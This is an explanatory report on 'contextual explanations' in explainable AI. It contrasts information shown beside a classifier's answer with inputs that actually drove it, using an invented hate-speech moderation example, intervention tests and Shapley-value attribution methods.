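# Contextual explanations: showing information that did not drive a model's answer

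## What is a contextual explanation?

A contextual explanation is related information that a system shows next to an automated answer, even though the information did not drive that answer. It might be the past offences of a post's author, similar cases, a person's contacts, or web pages that a search finds after a chatbot has written its reply. A causal explanation identifies what made a model give a particular answer, so changing that factor can change the answer. Writers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make computer models and their results understandable to people, use the word "explanation" for both.

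### A moderation case

In an invented example, a social network runs a program that looks for hateful posts. Someone writes, "People from the river district are vermin. They ruined the market. See you all Thursday," and the program flags the post. A moderator must decide whether to take it down. Her screen shows the post with the word "vermin" highlighted, a note that the network removed three of the author's posts in the past year, and a list of six suspended accounts that the author follows. The program received only the text of the post. Meske and Bunde have designed a real interface for reviewing hate speech, but this example uses an invented one to keep the arithmetic simple.

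The program is a model, a rule that computes an output from an input using numbers that a training procedure set from earlier examples. It is also a classifier, which is a model that sorts things into classes. Its input is the text. Its features, the separate properties of the input used in the calculation, are the presence or absence of each word. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, and the network flags any post that scores 0.80 or more. Suppose the rule starts at −2.0, adds 4.0 for "vermin", adds 0.3 for "ruined" and adds nothing for the other words in the post. The sum is 2.3, which the logistic function (a standard formula that converts any number to one between 0 and 1) turns into 0.91.

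The figures 4.0 and 0.3 are local feature importances, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to one answer. In a linear model, they can be read directly from the model. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) defines a feature's effect as its coefficient, which is set during training, multiplied by its value in the given case.

Most models in use are too large for this, so researchers use a separate procedure to produce an explanation after the answer, known as a post hoc explanation. LIME, one of the best-known methods, generates variations of the case, collects the model's answers to them and fits a small linear model to the results. The small model may not describe the large one accurately. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's answer depended on. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs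 and Vogt, 2020) describes an unfaithful method as one that does not really reflect the inner workings of the model. In the moderation case, a highlight on "Thursday" would be unfaithful.

The line about the author's record is also post hoc, since a database query fetches it after the post is flagged. But the line is true, and by itself it doesn't describe the classifier. It becomes a false account of the classifier's decision only if the designer prints "Why this post was flagged" above it. Plain context differs from an unfaithful explanation, which describes the model's computation incorrectly, because it doesn't describe the computation at all.

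### What drove the answer

An item drove the answer if the model used it to compute the answer, so that the output depends on it. This idea draws on the philosopher James Woodward's theory that an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies the theory to machine learning, using causal models that describe how an output would change under various interventions. An intervention changes one item while holding the others fixed. Deleting "vermin" from the post lowers the score to 0.15, well under the threshold. Changing the author's record from three removals to none leaves the score at 0.91, because the rule does not use that number.

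A correlation between records and flags does not show that the records drove the flags. People who have written hateful posts before probably write more of them, so across a million posts the network might find a strong link even though no record ever entered a calculation. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that purely associational measures are symmetric, may take in irrelevant information and cannot support reasoning about interventions. A person's hostility may well have produced both the record and the post, but for a given text, the record makes no difference to the score.

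Whatever appears on the moderator's screen therefore falls into one of three groups:

- Inputs that drove this answer. The word "vermin" is one.
- Inputs available to the model that made no difference here. The word "Thursday" reached the classifier and added nothing.
- Information the model never received. The author's record belongs here, as does the list of suspended accounts. That list shows part of the author's network neighbourhood, which consists of the people, accounts or items within a stated number of links of the one under judgement.

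A contextual explanation consists of related information that either did not affect the model's answer or was never given to the model. The clearest examples, such as the author's record, are information the model never received.

Sorting items this way depends on which answer is being explained. Removing "ruined" lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.88, but the post still crosses the threshold, so the word drove the score but not the flag. The sorting also holds only for one version of one model. If the network's engineers add past removals as a feature next month, the line about them will describe a cause, but the moderator's screen will look the same. Telling the two situations apart requires something like an intervention, or knowledge of how the system works.

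### Other meanings of "contextual"

Researchers do not use the term consistently. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) contains the most careful attempt at a definition. An ontology here is a machine-readable scheme of categories and the relations between them, and this one is meant to help designers choose among nine types of explanation drawn from earlier literature. In its table of types, a contextual explanation refers to information beyond the explicit inputs and output, such as facts about the user, the situation and the broader environment, "that affected the computation". The sample question for this type asks what broader information prompted the recommendation. The author's record would not qualify under that definition, because the classifier never used it. The definition covers background that *did* drive the answer, which is close to the reverse of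 the usage in this report.

The paper's formal definition is looser than its prose definition. It requires the explanation to rest on a system recommendation and on contextual knowledge about a situation or about the record of the object being judged. It doesn't require the recommendation to have used that knowledge, even though the ontology has a relation for this and applies it to scientific explanations, which can qualify by resting on a recommendation that *used* scientific knowledge. Read strictly, the formal definition therefore includes the author's record, which the prose definition excludes. In the paper's only worked example, a choice between two diabetes drugs, the contextual knowledge does affect the recommendation, because the patient's hyperglycaemia is an input to the task that rejects the first drug.

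The same first author later used the term more loosely. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, describes a system that predicts the risk of chronic kidney disease and has a separate module that answers questions using patient data and clinical guidelines. She calls these answers contextual explanations because they help clinicians interpret the predictions. A guideline passage can do this even if the system did not use it to calculate the risk, so this usage is much closer to the one in the moderation case.

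Two techniques with "contextual" in their names give causal explanations. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) split the input into a context c and a set of readable attributes x. A neural network turns the context into the parameters θ of a simple model, which makes the prediction from the attributes. In the simplest version, θ is a fixed function of c, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum θᵀx. One of their tasks is to classify households as poor or not poor. The context is a satellite image, which determines the weights applied to answers from a household survey, so the weights can differ between city and countryside. The simple model both produces the answer and explains it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues contrast this with LIME, where the explaining model and the predicting model are fitted separately and never affect each other.

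Suppose the social network rebuilt its classifier this way, with the author's record as the context. The classifier might learn a weight of 4.0 on "vermin" for authors with past removals and 1.5 for authors with none. The river-district post would then score 0.91 if its author had past removals and 0.45 if not, so it would go to a moderator only in the first case. The context in this design is an input that strongly affects the score.

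Contextual Importance and Utility is a way of measuring what inputs do. Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2020), in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*, hold most inputs fixed, vary one (or several), and record the highest and lowest outputs that result, Cmax and Cmin. With y as the actual output and absmax and absmin as the ends of the output's range, the two measures are

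CI = (Cmax − Cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

CU = (y − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Importance is the share of the output's range that an input can cover, and utility is where the actual output sits within that share. For one car in Anjomshoae and colleagues' data, varying the price moved the preference score between 13 and 79, so price had an importance of 66 per cent. In the moderation case, adding or deleting "vermin" moves the score between 0.15 and 0.91, which gives an importance of 0.76 and a utility of 1. "Thursday" has an importance of 0, and importance cannot be calculated for the author's record. In practice, Anjomshoae and colleagues estimate the extremes by feeding in many random values. They chose the word "contextual" because importance depends on the situation. For example, warm clothes matter more in cold weather and sunscreen matters less. The context is the set of input values held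 fixed, and the method is a form of intervention.

### Justification and description

An older and more useful distinction here is between describing how an answer came about and justifying it, which means arguing that it is a good answer. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of a justification as explaining why a decision is good without necessarily aiming to explain the actual decision-making process. For example, "The word 'vermin' added 4.0" describes how the flag came about, while "The post likens a group of people to pests, which the network's rules forbid" justifies the flag, and would do so equally well if a coin toss had produced it.

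The distinction goes back to expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by hand. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early systems explained their decisions by stating their rules in words. Researchers found this inadequate and began to supply arguments for the decisions as well. Still, a description of the rules often also justified the decision, since a user who could follow the rules could judge whether they were sensible. Biran and McKeown argue that this is no longer true with machine learning. A doctor or an investor may look at every coefficient of a model and still not know whether to trust its prediction.

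Their own remedy is a hybrid. The program assigns each feature a role by comparing its effect in this case with its usual effect for the predicted class. If a feature usually has a strong effect, a strong effect in this case is normal evidence and a weak one is missing evidence. The program describes these roles in sentences, then adds definitions of the features, which an earlier search extracted from Wikipedia. The sentences about roles describe the model's calculation, while the definitions are context in the full sense because they were never part of the model's input.

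To test the method, Biran and McKeown trained a classifier with 23 features to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over ten business days. It was right 58.5 per cent of the time, so users had good reason to question it. Participants chose to buy or avoid anonymous stocks after seeing the prediction alone, a graphic of feature effects, a text, or both the graphic and the text. The method significantly improved their judgement of which predictions were correct, and they were more satisfied with the justification. This is indirect evidence about context, because the text mixed causal sentences with definitions and the study did not test the two separately.

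Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, are the other standard example. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) explained film recommendations through labels, or tags, that users had attached to films. A typical explanation, as given in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (Vig, 2010), is that the system recommends *Fargo* because it is very quirky and Maria likes quirky films. Maria's liking for the tag comes from her ratings of films that carry it, and the tag's relevance to *Fargo* comes from a correlation between liking quirky films and rating *Fargo* highly. Algorithms built for the explanation produce both figures, and the word "because" implies more than a correlation can show. More than 80 per cent of the people who evaluated the best interface agreed that it met its goals, one of which was to help them understand why the system had recommended an item. This measures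 how well people felt they understood, but not whether the recommendation would have changed without the tag, so it too is indirect evidence.

*What Did I Say Again?* (2024) credits Vig and colleagues with distinguishing justification from transparency, which concerns how the mechanism operates. Guesmi and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *Justification vs. Transparency*. They describe transparency as faithfully exposing the reasoning, and justification as conveying a conceptual model that may differ from the underlying algorithm.

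Justification and context overlap, but they are not the same. A justification can rely entirely on features that drove the answer, as most of Biran and McKeown's sentences do. Context doesn't have to support the answer. For example, if the moderator's screen showed that the author lives in the river district and was teasing her neighbours, that context would count against the flag.

### Whether context deserves the name

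One can argue that context is an explanation because explanations serve the recipient's goals. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* holds that a text becomes an explanation only through the interaction of the material offered, the recipient's knowledge, the situation and the recipient's goals. The moderator's goal is to decide about a post. An exact account of the classifier's arithmetic may not help her do that, while the record of earlier removals may tell her whether the post is part of a pattern. When Chari and colleagues worked with diabetes specialists on a prototype, they found that contextual and everyday explanations were needed more than half the time. This evidence is indirect, since some of that contextual knowledge informed the diagnosis or the drug recommendation. Philosophy doesn't limit the word "explanation" to causes either, and the survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable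 AI* (2024) notes that earlier work has also framed explanations as non-causal or deductive.

More direct evidence comes from *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), which studied recommendations that told users what they would gain, or what harm they would avoid, by following them. Participants were more satisfied with these explanations than with ones based on an item's content. They did not rate them as more transparent, which the study attributes to the lack of information about how the system arrived at its suggestions. So material that leaves out the mechanism can help people choose. But the consequences of a choice are different from a person's record, so the finding should not be extended to moderators.

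One objection to calling this context an explanation is that someone who asks why the classifier flagged a post is asking about the classifier, and the author's record doesn't answer that question. The definition that *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* itself adopts would also exclude the record, since it requires an explanation to help people understand some aspect of a model or algorithm. Another objection is that a designer who doesn't have to describe the computation can pick whatever context makes the answer look good. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes transparency from persuasiveness, which is an explanation's power to make users click and does not depend on whether the explanation honestly reflects the model. In one definition collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), the provider even offers explanations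 in order to "convince the recipient to comply".

The two sides are mostly talking about different questions. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer. The scope of a record about the post's author includes "Is this person a repeat offender?" but not "What made the classifier flag this post?" The name "contextual explanation" is defensible as long as the screen makes clear which question the material answers.

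An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that an explanation cannot support, and it can do harm even when every fact on the screen is true. Suppose the moderator thinks the classifier flagged the post partly because of the three removals. She may then assume that the score of 0.91 already includes them and give them no further weight, although they are evidence the classifier never had. If the engineers later add the record to the model and she assumes the score still excludes it, she will count the same three removals twice.

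## How can one test whether the information shown drove the answer?

If the moderator doesn't know whether the score already includes the three removals, she might ignore them or count them twice. She can find out with an intervention, changing one item at a time. If the output changes, the item drove the answer. If the output stays the same whatever value the item takes, the item is almost always context. The exceptions involve redundant inputs and training data.

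### A worked example

A smaller invented classifier keeps the arithmetic short. It checks a post for a slur and for a threat, and each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With s as the logistic function, the score is

s(−2 + 3·slur + 1·threat)

Suppose a post contains a slur but no threat, and its author has 12 past offences. Its score is s(1), or 0.73. Changing the 12 offences to 0 leaves the score at 0.73, so the author's record did not drive it. Restoring the 12 offences and deleting the slur lowers the score to s(−2), or 0.12, which shows that the slur drove it.

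Suppose another classifier uses the same rule but adds 0.1 for each past offence. It gives the post 0.73 if the author has no past offences and s(2.2), or 0.90, if the author has 12. At the network's threshold of 0.80, whether the post is flagged now depends on the author's record.

| Post | Past offences | Text-only score | Score with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur, no threat | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
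| Slur, no threat | 12 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| No slur, no threat | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No slur, no threat | 12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The text-only classifier doesn't take the record as an input, so changing the record can't change its score. Anyone who can see the full list of inputs can confirm this without a rerun. But outsiders usually can't see that list, and a network may also add steps around a classifier, such as a rule that later raises the scores of known offenders. The test should therefore cover the whole system that produces the number on the screen.

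The tester also has to choose what the item changes to. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that one can ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should be instead. In the classifier that uses the record, going from 12 offences to 0 lowers the score by 0.17, while going from 12 to 11 lowers it by 0.01. A single swap that leaves the score unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the item, since a classifier that counted offences only from the twentieth onwards would give the same score for 0 and 12.

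### Why a correlation is not enough

As in the river-district case, records can correlate with scores that don't depend on them. Suppose authors with clean records write 1,000 posts, 20 of which contain a slur, and authors with 12 offences write another 1,000, 200 of which contain one. None of the posts contains a threat. The average score is 0.13 for the clean authors and 0.24 for the repeat offenders. An analyst who plotted scores against records might conclude that past offences raise the score. But the link disappears if she sorts the posts by content, because in both groups every post with a slur scores 0.73 and every other post scores 0.12.

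The correlation between users' past offences and their use of slurs has to be measured on a real network. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the users who posted it, although those characteristics are not the same as past offences.

People have run rough interventions on commercial systems. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* recounts that Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but a similar picture with a light-skinned person "electronic device". That comparison alone proves little, because two separate photographs differ in many ways. When users recoloured the skin in the first picture, the label changed to "monocular". This is much closer to an intervention, though the edit was crude and may have altered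 more than skin colour. In another case, researchers used the same photographs of skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely a commercial program was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

The paper proposes its own method for cases where nobody can edit the input realistically or rerun the model. An analyst lists features that people can understand, records the model's outputs and applies an algorithm called FCI. The algorithm checks which associations disappear after accounting for other variables, and uses the pattern to draw a graph. Some arrows mark a cause of the output, others mark an association due to an unmeasured common cause, and others leave both possibilities open.

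In a simulation, vertical bars and circles in an image made a response more likely. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles correlated with the response without causing it, much as past offences correlate with the text-only scores. The researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 such images to predict the response, and it was 81 per cent accurate. They then left circles off the list of features, as an analyst with incomplete information might. The algorithm still marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and attributed the link with rectangles to a hidden common cause. The researchers knew what caused the response, but they only inferred from the network's accuracy that it had learned the same causes. They could have tested this directly by adding and removing rectangles and checking whether the network's output changed.

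### A model that does use the author

*Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (Mosca, Wich and Groh, 2021) compares two neural networks that classify tweets as racist, sexist or neither. The text model received only the words of the tweet. The social model also received all the words in that author's tweets in the dataset, and the author's links to other accounts through following. The social model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.872 overall, against 0.829 for the text model. On sexist tweets, the scores were 0.832 and 0.703. On a second dataset, which had less information about users, the gain was only from 0.876 to 0.886.

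Mosca and his colleagues also ran an intervention, because better average accuracy doesn't show that data about the author changed any particular answer. They wrote an anti-Muslim tweet and submitted it to the social model under three different authors. The model put the probability that the tweet was racist at 64 per cent when the author had posted other racist tweets, 12 per cent when the author had posted sexist tweets, and 19 per cent when the author had posted nothing hateful. The text model, whose output cannot vary with the author, gave the same tweet 75 per cent.

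This is direct evidence that information about the author drove the social model's answer. It comes from one tweet and one randomly chosen author of each type, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. The swap changed the vocabulary and the follower links together, so it can't separate their effects. A narrower test would swap one and keep the other. An edit Mosca and colleagues made to the text has the same problem. When they changed the target of the tweet from Muslims to black people, the text model's probability fell from 75 to 24 per cent, but they had also replaced "god" with "slang".

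If a moderator saw the author's earlier tweets beside the social model's answer, they would be part of the cause, but the same tweets would only be context beside the text model's answer. The study had no participants read such screens, so it did not test whether people can tell these cases apart. Its follower data were also a simple list of links, and the test is harder to interpret with graph neural networks, which pass information along such links.

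### Three different causal questions

"Why did this post come down?" can be a question about the model, the author or the moderator. Each has its own answer and its own test:

- **What caused the model's output?** In the text-only classifier, the slur did. The test is to edit the input and run the model again.
- **What caused the author's behaviour?** It might be a quarrel, a long-held prejudice or the example of friends. A test would have to change something in people's lives, ideally at random, and see whether they wrote fewer slurs.
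- **What caused the moderator's decision?** She may have removed the post because of the 12 offences, even though the score ignored them. The test is to show the same post to different moderators, with and without the record.

An item can be a cause in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, if moderators remove more posts when they see the record, the record drove their decisions, but this doesn't show that the record drove the score.

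Karimi (2026), in *Position*, draws part of this distinction by sorting requests for explanation into those about the data, the model or a single output. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one output. Karimi uses "decision" to mean the system's output, so the moderator's decision needs its own category. He argues that a true causal model of the relevant system is necessary and sufficient for complete answers, under assumptions such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. That requirement is far easier to meet for a program than for a person, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it repeatedly with different inputs, but nobody can observe what the author would have done without the quarrel.

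Janzing and colleagues formalize the separation by distinguishing an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal. In a test, the tester enters a different value, but the object stays the same. For example, typing 0 in place of 12 doesn't change the author's past. The tester needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not why people offend.

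### How an attribution method can credit an unused feature

Many explanation tools show local feature importances as a bar chart. With one widely used family of methods, a feature the model didn't use can still have a bar, depending on a technical choice.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount it adds to the payoff. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so each player's share is the average over every possible order. When researchers apply this to a model, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. They then have to decide what the model's output is when only some of the features are known.

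The conditional version, also called the observational version, computes the expected output given the known features, using them to estimate the rest. The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the rest from their usual distribution, ignoring any connection between the two groups.

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which x₁ and x₂ are fair coins that always land the same way, so the pair is (0,0) half the time and (1,1) half the time. The model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. For the case (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between x₁ and x₂.

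| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and interventional expectations differ only when x₂ alone is known. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is also 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand doesn't affect x₁, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the interventional expectation is 0.5.

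Each coin's credit is its average contribution over the two orders in which the coins can be added. Under the conditional version, whichever coin is added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each coin averages (0.5 + 0)/2, or 0.25. Under the interventional version, x₁ adds 0.5 in both orders and x₂ adds 0, so their averages are 0.5 and 0. The conditional chart therefore gives half the credit to a coin that the model never uses. If x₁ were a slur and x₂ a past offence that always went with it, the chart would give the offence half the credit for the score.

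Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing with medical data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress. The fitted model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave non-zero credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that in a fairness review this could make people believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

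### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing and his co-authors argue that the interventional version is correct because attribution is about how changing an input affects the output. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. SHAP's creators defined the values conditionally, but found those hard to compute and approximated them with what amounts to the interventional version. Janzing and his co-authors think the approximation was the right quantity, and that later efforts to estimate the conditional values more accurately were a mistake.

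They also compared the versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional values were closer to this standard, but this is not fully independent evidence for them, because the standard already assumes that the coefficients are what needs explaining.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue from a rule called Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature that never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. The conditional version breaks this rule. It is also very sensitive to sparse data when computed directly from the training examples. If every measurement for a patient is unique in the dataset, learning any one of them identifies the patient, so all the features receive equal credit. Their preferred remedy, Baseline Shapley, fills in missing features from one reference case, which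 the user has to choose. In the coin example with (0,0) as the reference, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 0. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no choice of reference is compelling.

One objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible cases. To find the effect of x₂ alone, it includes the pair (0,1), which the coins never produce. A model's behaviour on inputs unlike anything in its training data may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

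Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. The interventional version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with the features the model used. They suggest such credit may help reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers excluded, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis can also do this.

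They then tried the versions on two practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. For a cancer dataset, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one did. A sparse model may use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, but a biologist looking for candidates wants to see the whole group.

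The loan result comes from a test that itself intervenes on the model's inputs, which favors the interventional version. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being "true to the model" means considering a model apart from the setting in which people use it, which makes it hard to assess the effect on real populations. A real applicant can't change her income to the average without other parts of her life changing too.

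*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to meet that objection by accounting for how features affect one another in the world. It divides a feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In the coin example, if x₂ physically determines how x₁ lands, then setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1, and x₂ receives a value of 0.25, all of it indirect. If x₁ determines x₂ instead, x₂ receives a value of 0. Using this method requires knowing, or assuming, which way the influence runs. Researchers still use both older versions, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends the interventional one for sparse models and the conditional one for highly correlated inputs.

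Interventional credit is the better choice for deciding whether an item drove an answer because, like the test, it measures the effect of changing the item. Conditional credit measures how much a feature tells an observer about the output. That can be worth knowing, but if the model did not use the feature, the credit is only context.

Even a method meant to describe the model needs checking. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied 30,000 small image classifiers with the same architecture but different training settings, such as the choice of optimiser. They generated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered, and measured how much the settings influenced the maps through the prediction and how much of the influence bypassed it. To estimate the second amount, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed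 the maps and compared them with the originals. In the most accurate models, more of the influence bypassed the prediction.

They regard this as undesirable, but two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful explanation should then differ between them. The study therefore shows that saliency maps reflect more than the prediction, but not that the extra information is false. It is indirect evidence about context, since the maps concern pixels that the models did receive. Highlighting alone does not establish that a feature drove the answer, so in practice one should change the feature and check whether the answer changes.

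### Limits of the test

Changing one item at a time can miss the influence of redundant inputs. Suppose a classifier adds 3 if a post contains a slur, a threat or both. A post with both scores 0.73. Deleting either one alone leaves the score at 0.73, which suggests that neither mattered, but deleting both lowers it to 0.12. The same thing can happen when two documents given to a chatbot contain the same fact. Changing items in combination solves this problem, but even ten items have 1,023 possible combinations to remove.

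Redundancy causes a different problem for methods that only observe, because ordinary data can't show which of two inputs a model uses if they always match, as the coins do. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* assumes such features don't occur. A tester who can enter the impossible pair (0,1) can immediately see which input the model uses. The unrealistic inputs that critics of the interventional version object to are therefore sometimes the only informative ones.

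The result can also depend on whether the tester measures the score or the label, as with the word "ruined" in the river-district post. In the classifier that uses the record, a post with a slur scores 0.79, just under the threshold, when the user has three past offences, and 0.802, just over it, when the user has four. In Mosca and colleagues' experiment, replacing a user who had written sexist tweets with one who had written no hateful tweets raised the probability of racism from 12 to 19 per cent, but the tweet was still classified as not hateful. Testers who report that an item "made no difference" should therefore specify whether they mean the score or the label.

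Proxies, which are inputs that stand in for something the model never receives, are harder to detect. Suppose the text-only classifier also adds 1.2 for a hashtag used almost entirely by people with long records. A post with the hashtag and a slur scores 0.90, the same score the other classifier gives an author with 12 offences. Changing the record still has no effect, so the test correctly finds that the record was not an input. But the network does treat repeat offenders differently, because the hashtag carries much of the same information. To find this, the tester has to suspect the hashtag and then change it.

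Changing the record on the screen won't reveal the influence of training examples. The network may have trained its classifier on the author's removed posts, among others, and those posts may have helped set the weight of 3 on slurs. They would then have contributed to today's score without being inputs to it. In Karimi and colleagues' causal diagram, the training data influence the model's weights, and the weights influence both the prediction and the explanation. To test for this influence, someone has to remove the old posts from the training data, retrain the model and compare the scores. This takes a full retraining for each example or group of examples tested, whereas changing an input takes only one more run of the finished model. Removing a single post may also change the score very little if thousands of similar posts remain.

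## What does context add to a human reviewer's decision?

Information that did not drive a model's answer may still be worth showing to a reviewer, because she has to judge the post, not the classifier. If the text is ambiguous, the most useful facts may be ones the classifier never had, such as what the author was replying to, who the post is about, or what the author has posted before.

Reviewers can also use such facts to correct the classifier, as when the river-district post turns out to be teasing among neighbours. *AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators*, a paper on a dashboard for moderators, attributes low agreement between people and machines partly to algorithms' lack of information about culture and social structures. Correcting the classifier's mistakes is the strongest argument for showing context, and a small calculation can show how much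 a piece of context helps.

### Weighing a flag and a record

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful and 800 are harmless. The odds that a post is hateful are the number of hateful posts divided by the number of harmless ones, or 0.25. A classifier that reads only the text flags 80 per cent of the hateful posts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A flag is therefore eight times as common among hateful posts, and this figure is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

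0.25 × 8 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent. The reviewer then sees that the network has removed some of the author's earlier posts. Suppose 30 per cent of the hateful posts come from authors with such a record, compared with 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The record has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds rise again:

2 × 3 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86 per cent. The same result appears if one counts the posts:

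| Posts | Hateful | Harmless | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Flagged, author has a record | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Flagged, author has no record | 112 | 72 | 61% |

Whether the record helps depends on how sure the reviewer must be before she removes a post. If the network requires her to be at least 80 per cent sure, she would never remove a post on the flag alone, but with the record she would remove 56 posts, 48 of them correctly. If the network required only 60 per cent, she would remove all 240 flagged posts with or without the record, so reading it would waste her time.

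Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the flag and the record are independent once we know whether the post is hateful. Among harmless posts, for example, flagged ones must be no more likely than others to come from authors with records. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the classifier mistakes a local slang for abuse, and moderators who relied on the same classifier removed posts in that slang last year. People who use the slang would then have both flags and records. If 24 of the 80 harmless flagged posts came from authors with records, instead of 8, the true probability that a flagged post by such an author is hateful would be 48 out of 72, or 67 per cent. The record would add nothing, and a reviewer who still multiplied by 3 would be too confident that the post was hateful.

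The ratio of 3 is also invented. It would be 1 on a network where past removals and hateful posts were unrelated. A network could measure the ratio from its own decisions if someone checked those decisions without looking at the records.

### Counting the record twice, or not at all

The same figures show how far off a reviewer's estimate can be if she is wrong about whether the model used the record. Suppose a second model combines the text and the record correctly and gives this post 86 per cent, where the text-only model gives 67. The reviewer starts from whichever number is on her screen and adjusts it for the record if she thinks the model left it out.

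| Did the model use the record? | Does the reviewer think it did? | Number on the screen | Her conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes | Yes | 86% | 86% |
| Yes | No | 86% | 95% |

The right answer is 86 per cent in every row. If the threshold for removing a post is 80 per cent, a reviewer who fails to count the record leaves the post up. A reviewer who counts it twice reaches 95 per cent. She removes the post, as she would at 86 per cent, but she might also suspend the account.

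### A screen built for moderators

Meske and Bunde (2022), in *Design principles for user interfaces in AI-based decision support systems*, built a screen that combines a causal explanation with context. Their classifier is a ready-made language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on four-fifths of a public dataset of 3,947 comments, of which 1,049 count as hate speech. It correctly labelled 86.46 per cent of the 790 comments kept for testing, whereas labelling every comment harmless would have scored 72 per cent.

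The classifier flagged 140 of the 219 hateful test comments and missed 79. It also wrongly flagged 28 of the 571 harmless ones. (The article's text swaps the two kinds of error, but its precision and recall figures match only the counts given here.) A hateful comment was therefore about 13 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of 13, and 83 per cent of the flagged test comments were hateful. On a network where one comment in a hundred is hateful, the same ratio would mean that only 12 per cent of flagged comments were hateful. A record with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to 28 per cent, so the reviewer would still have to decide mainly by reading the comment.

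The final screen shows the classification, a confidence percentage and the comment with the most influential words highlighted. It also shows two charts of the commenter's history of hate speech and a list of earlier actions against them. The classifier works from the text, so the charts and the list are context. The moderator can take action, contact the commenter or reclassify the comment.

Meske and Bunde developed this design in three rounds, with 641 participants in all. They first showed static screens of five cases to 11 people who had moderated on social media, and interviewed them about the screens. One interviewee wanted to know what actions the network had taken against the user in the past, so Meske and Bunde added the user's past sanctions. They dropped a bar chart of word weights because interviewees found it redundant, and one saw no value in it for making a decision. The interviewees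 wanted more of one kind of context and less of the causal explanation, though one also found the number of charts overwhelming.

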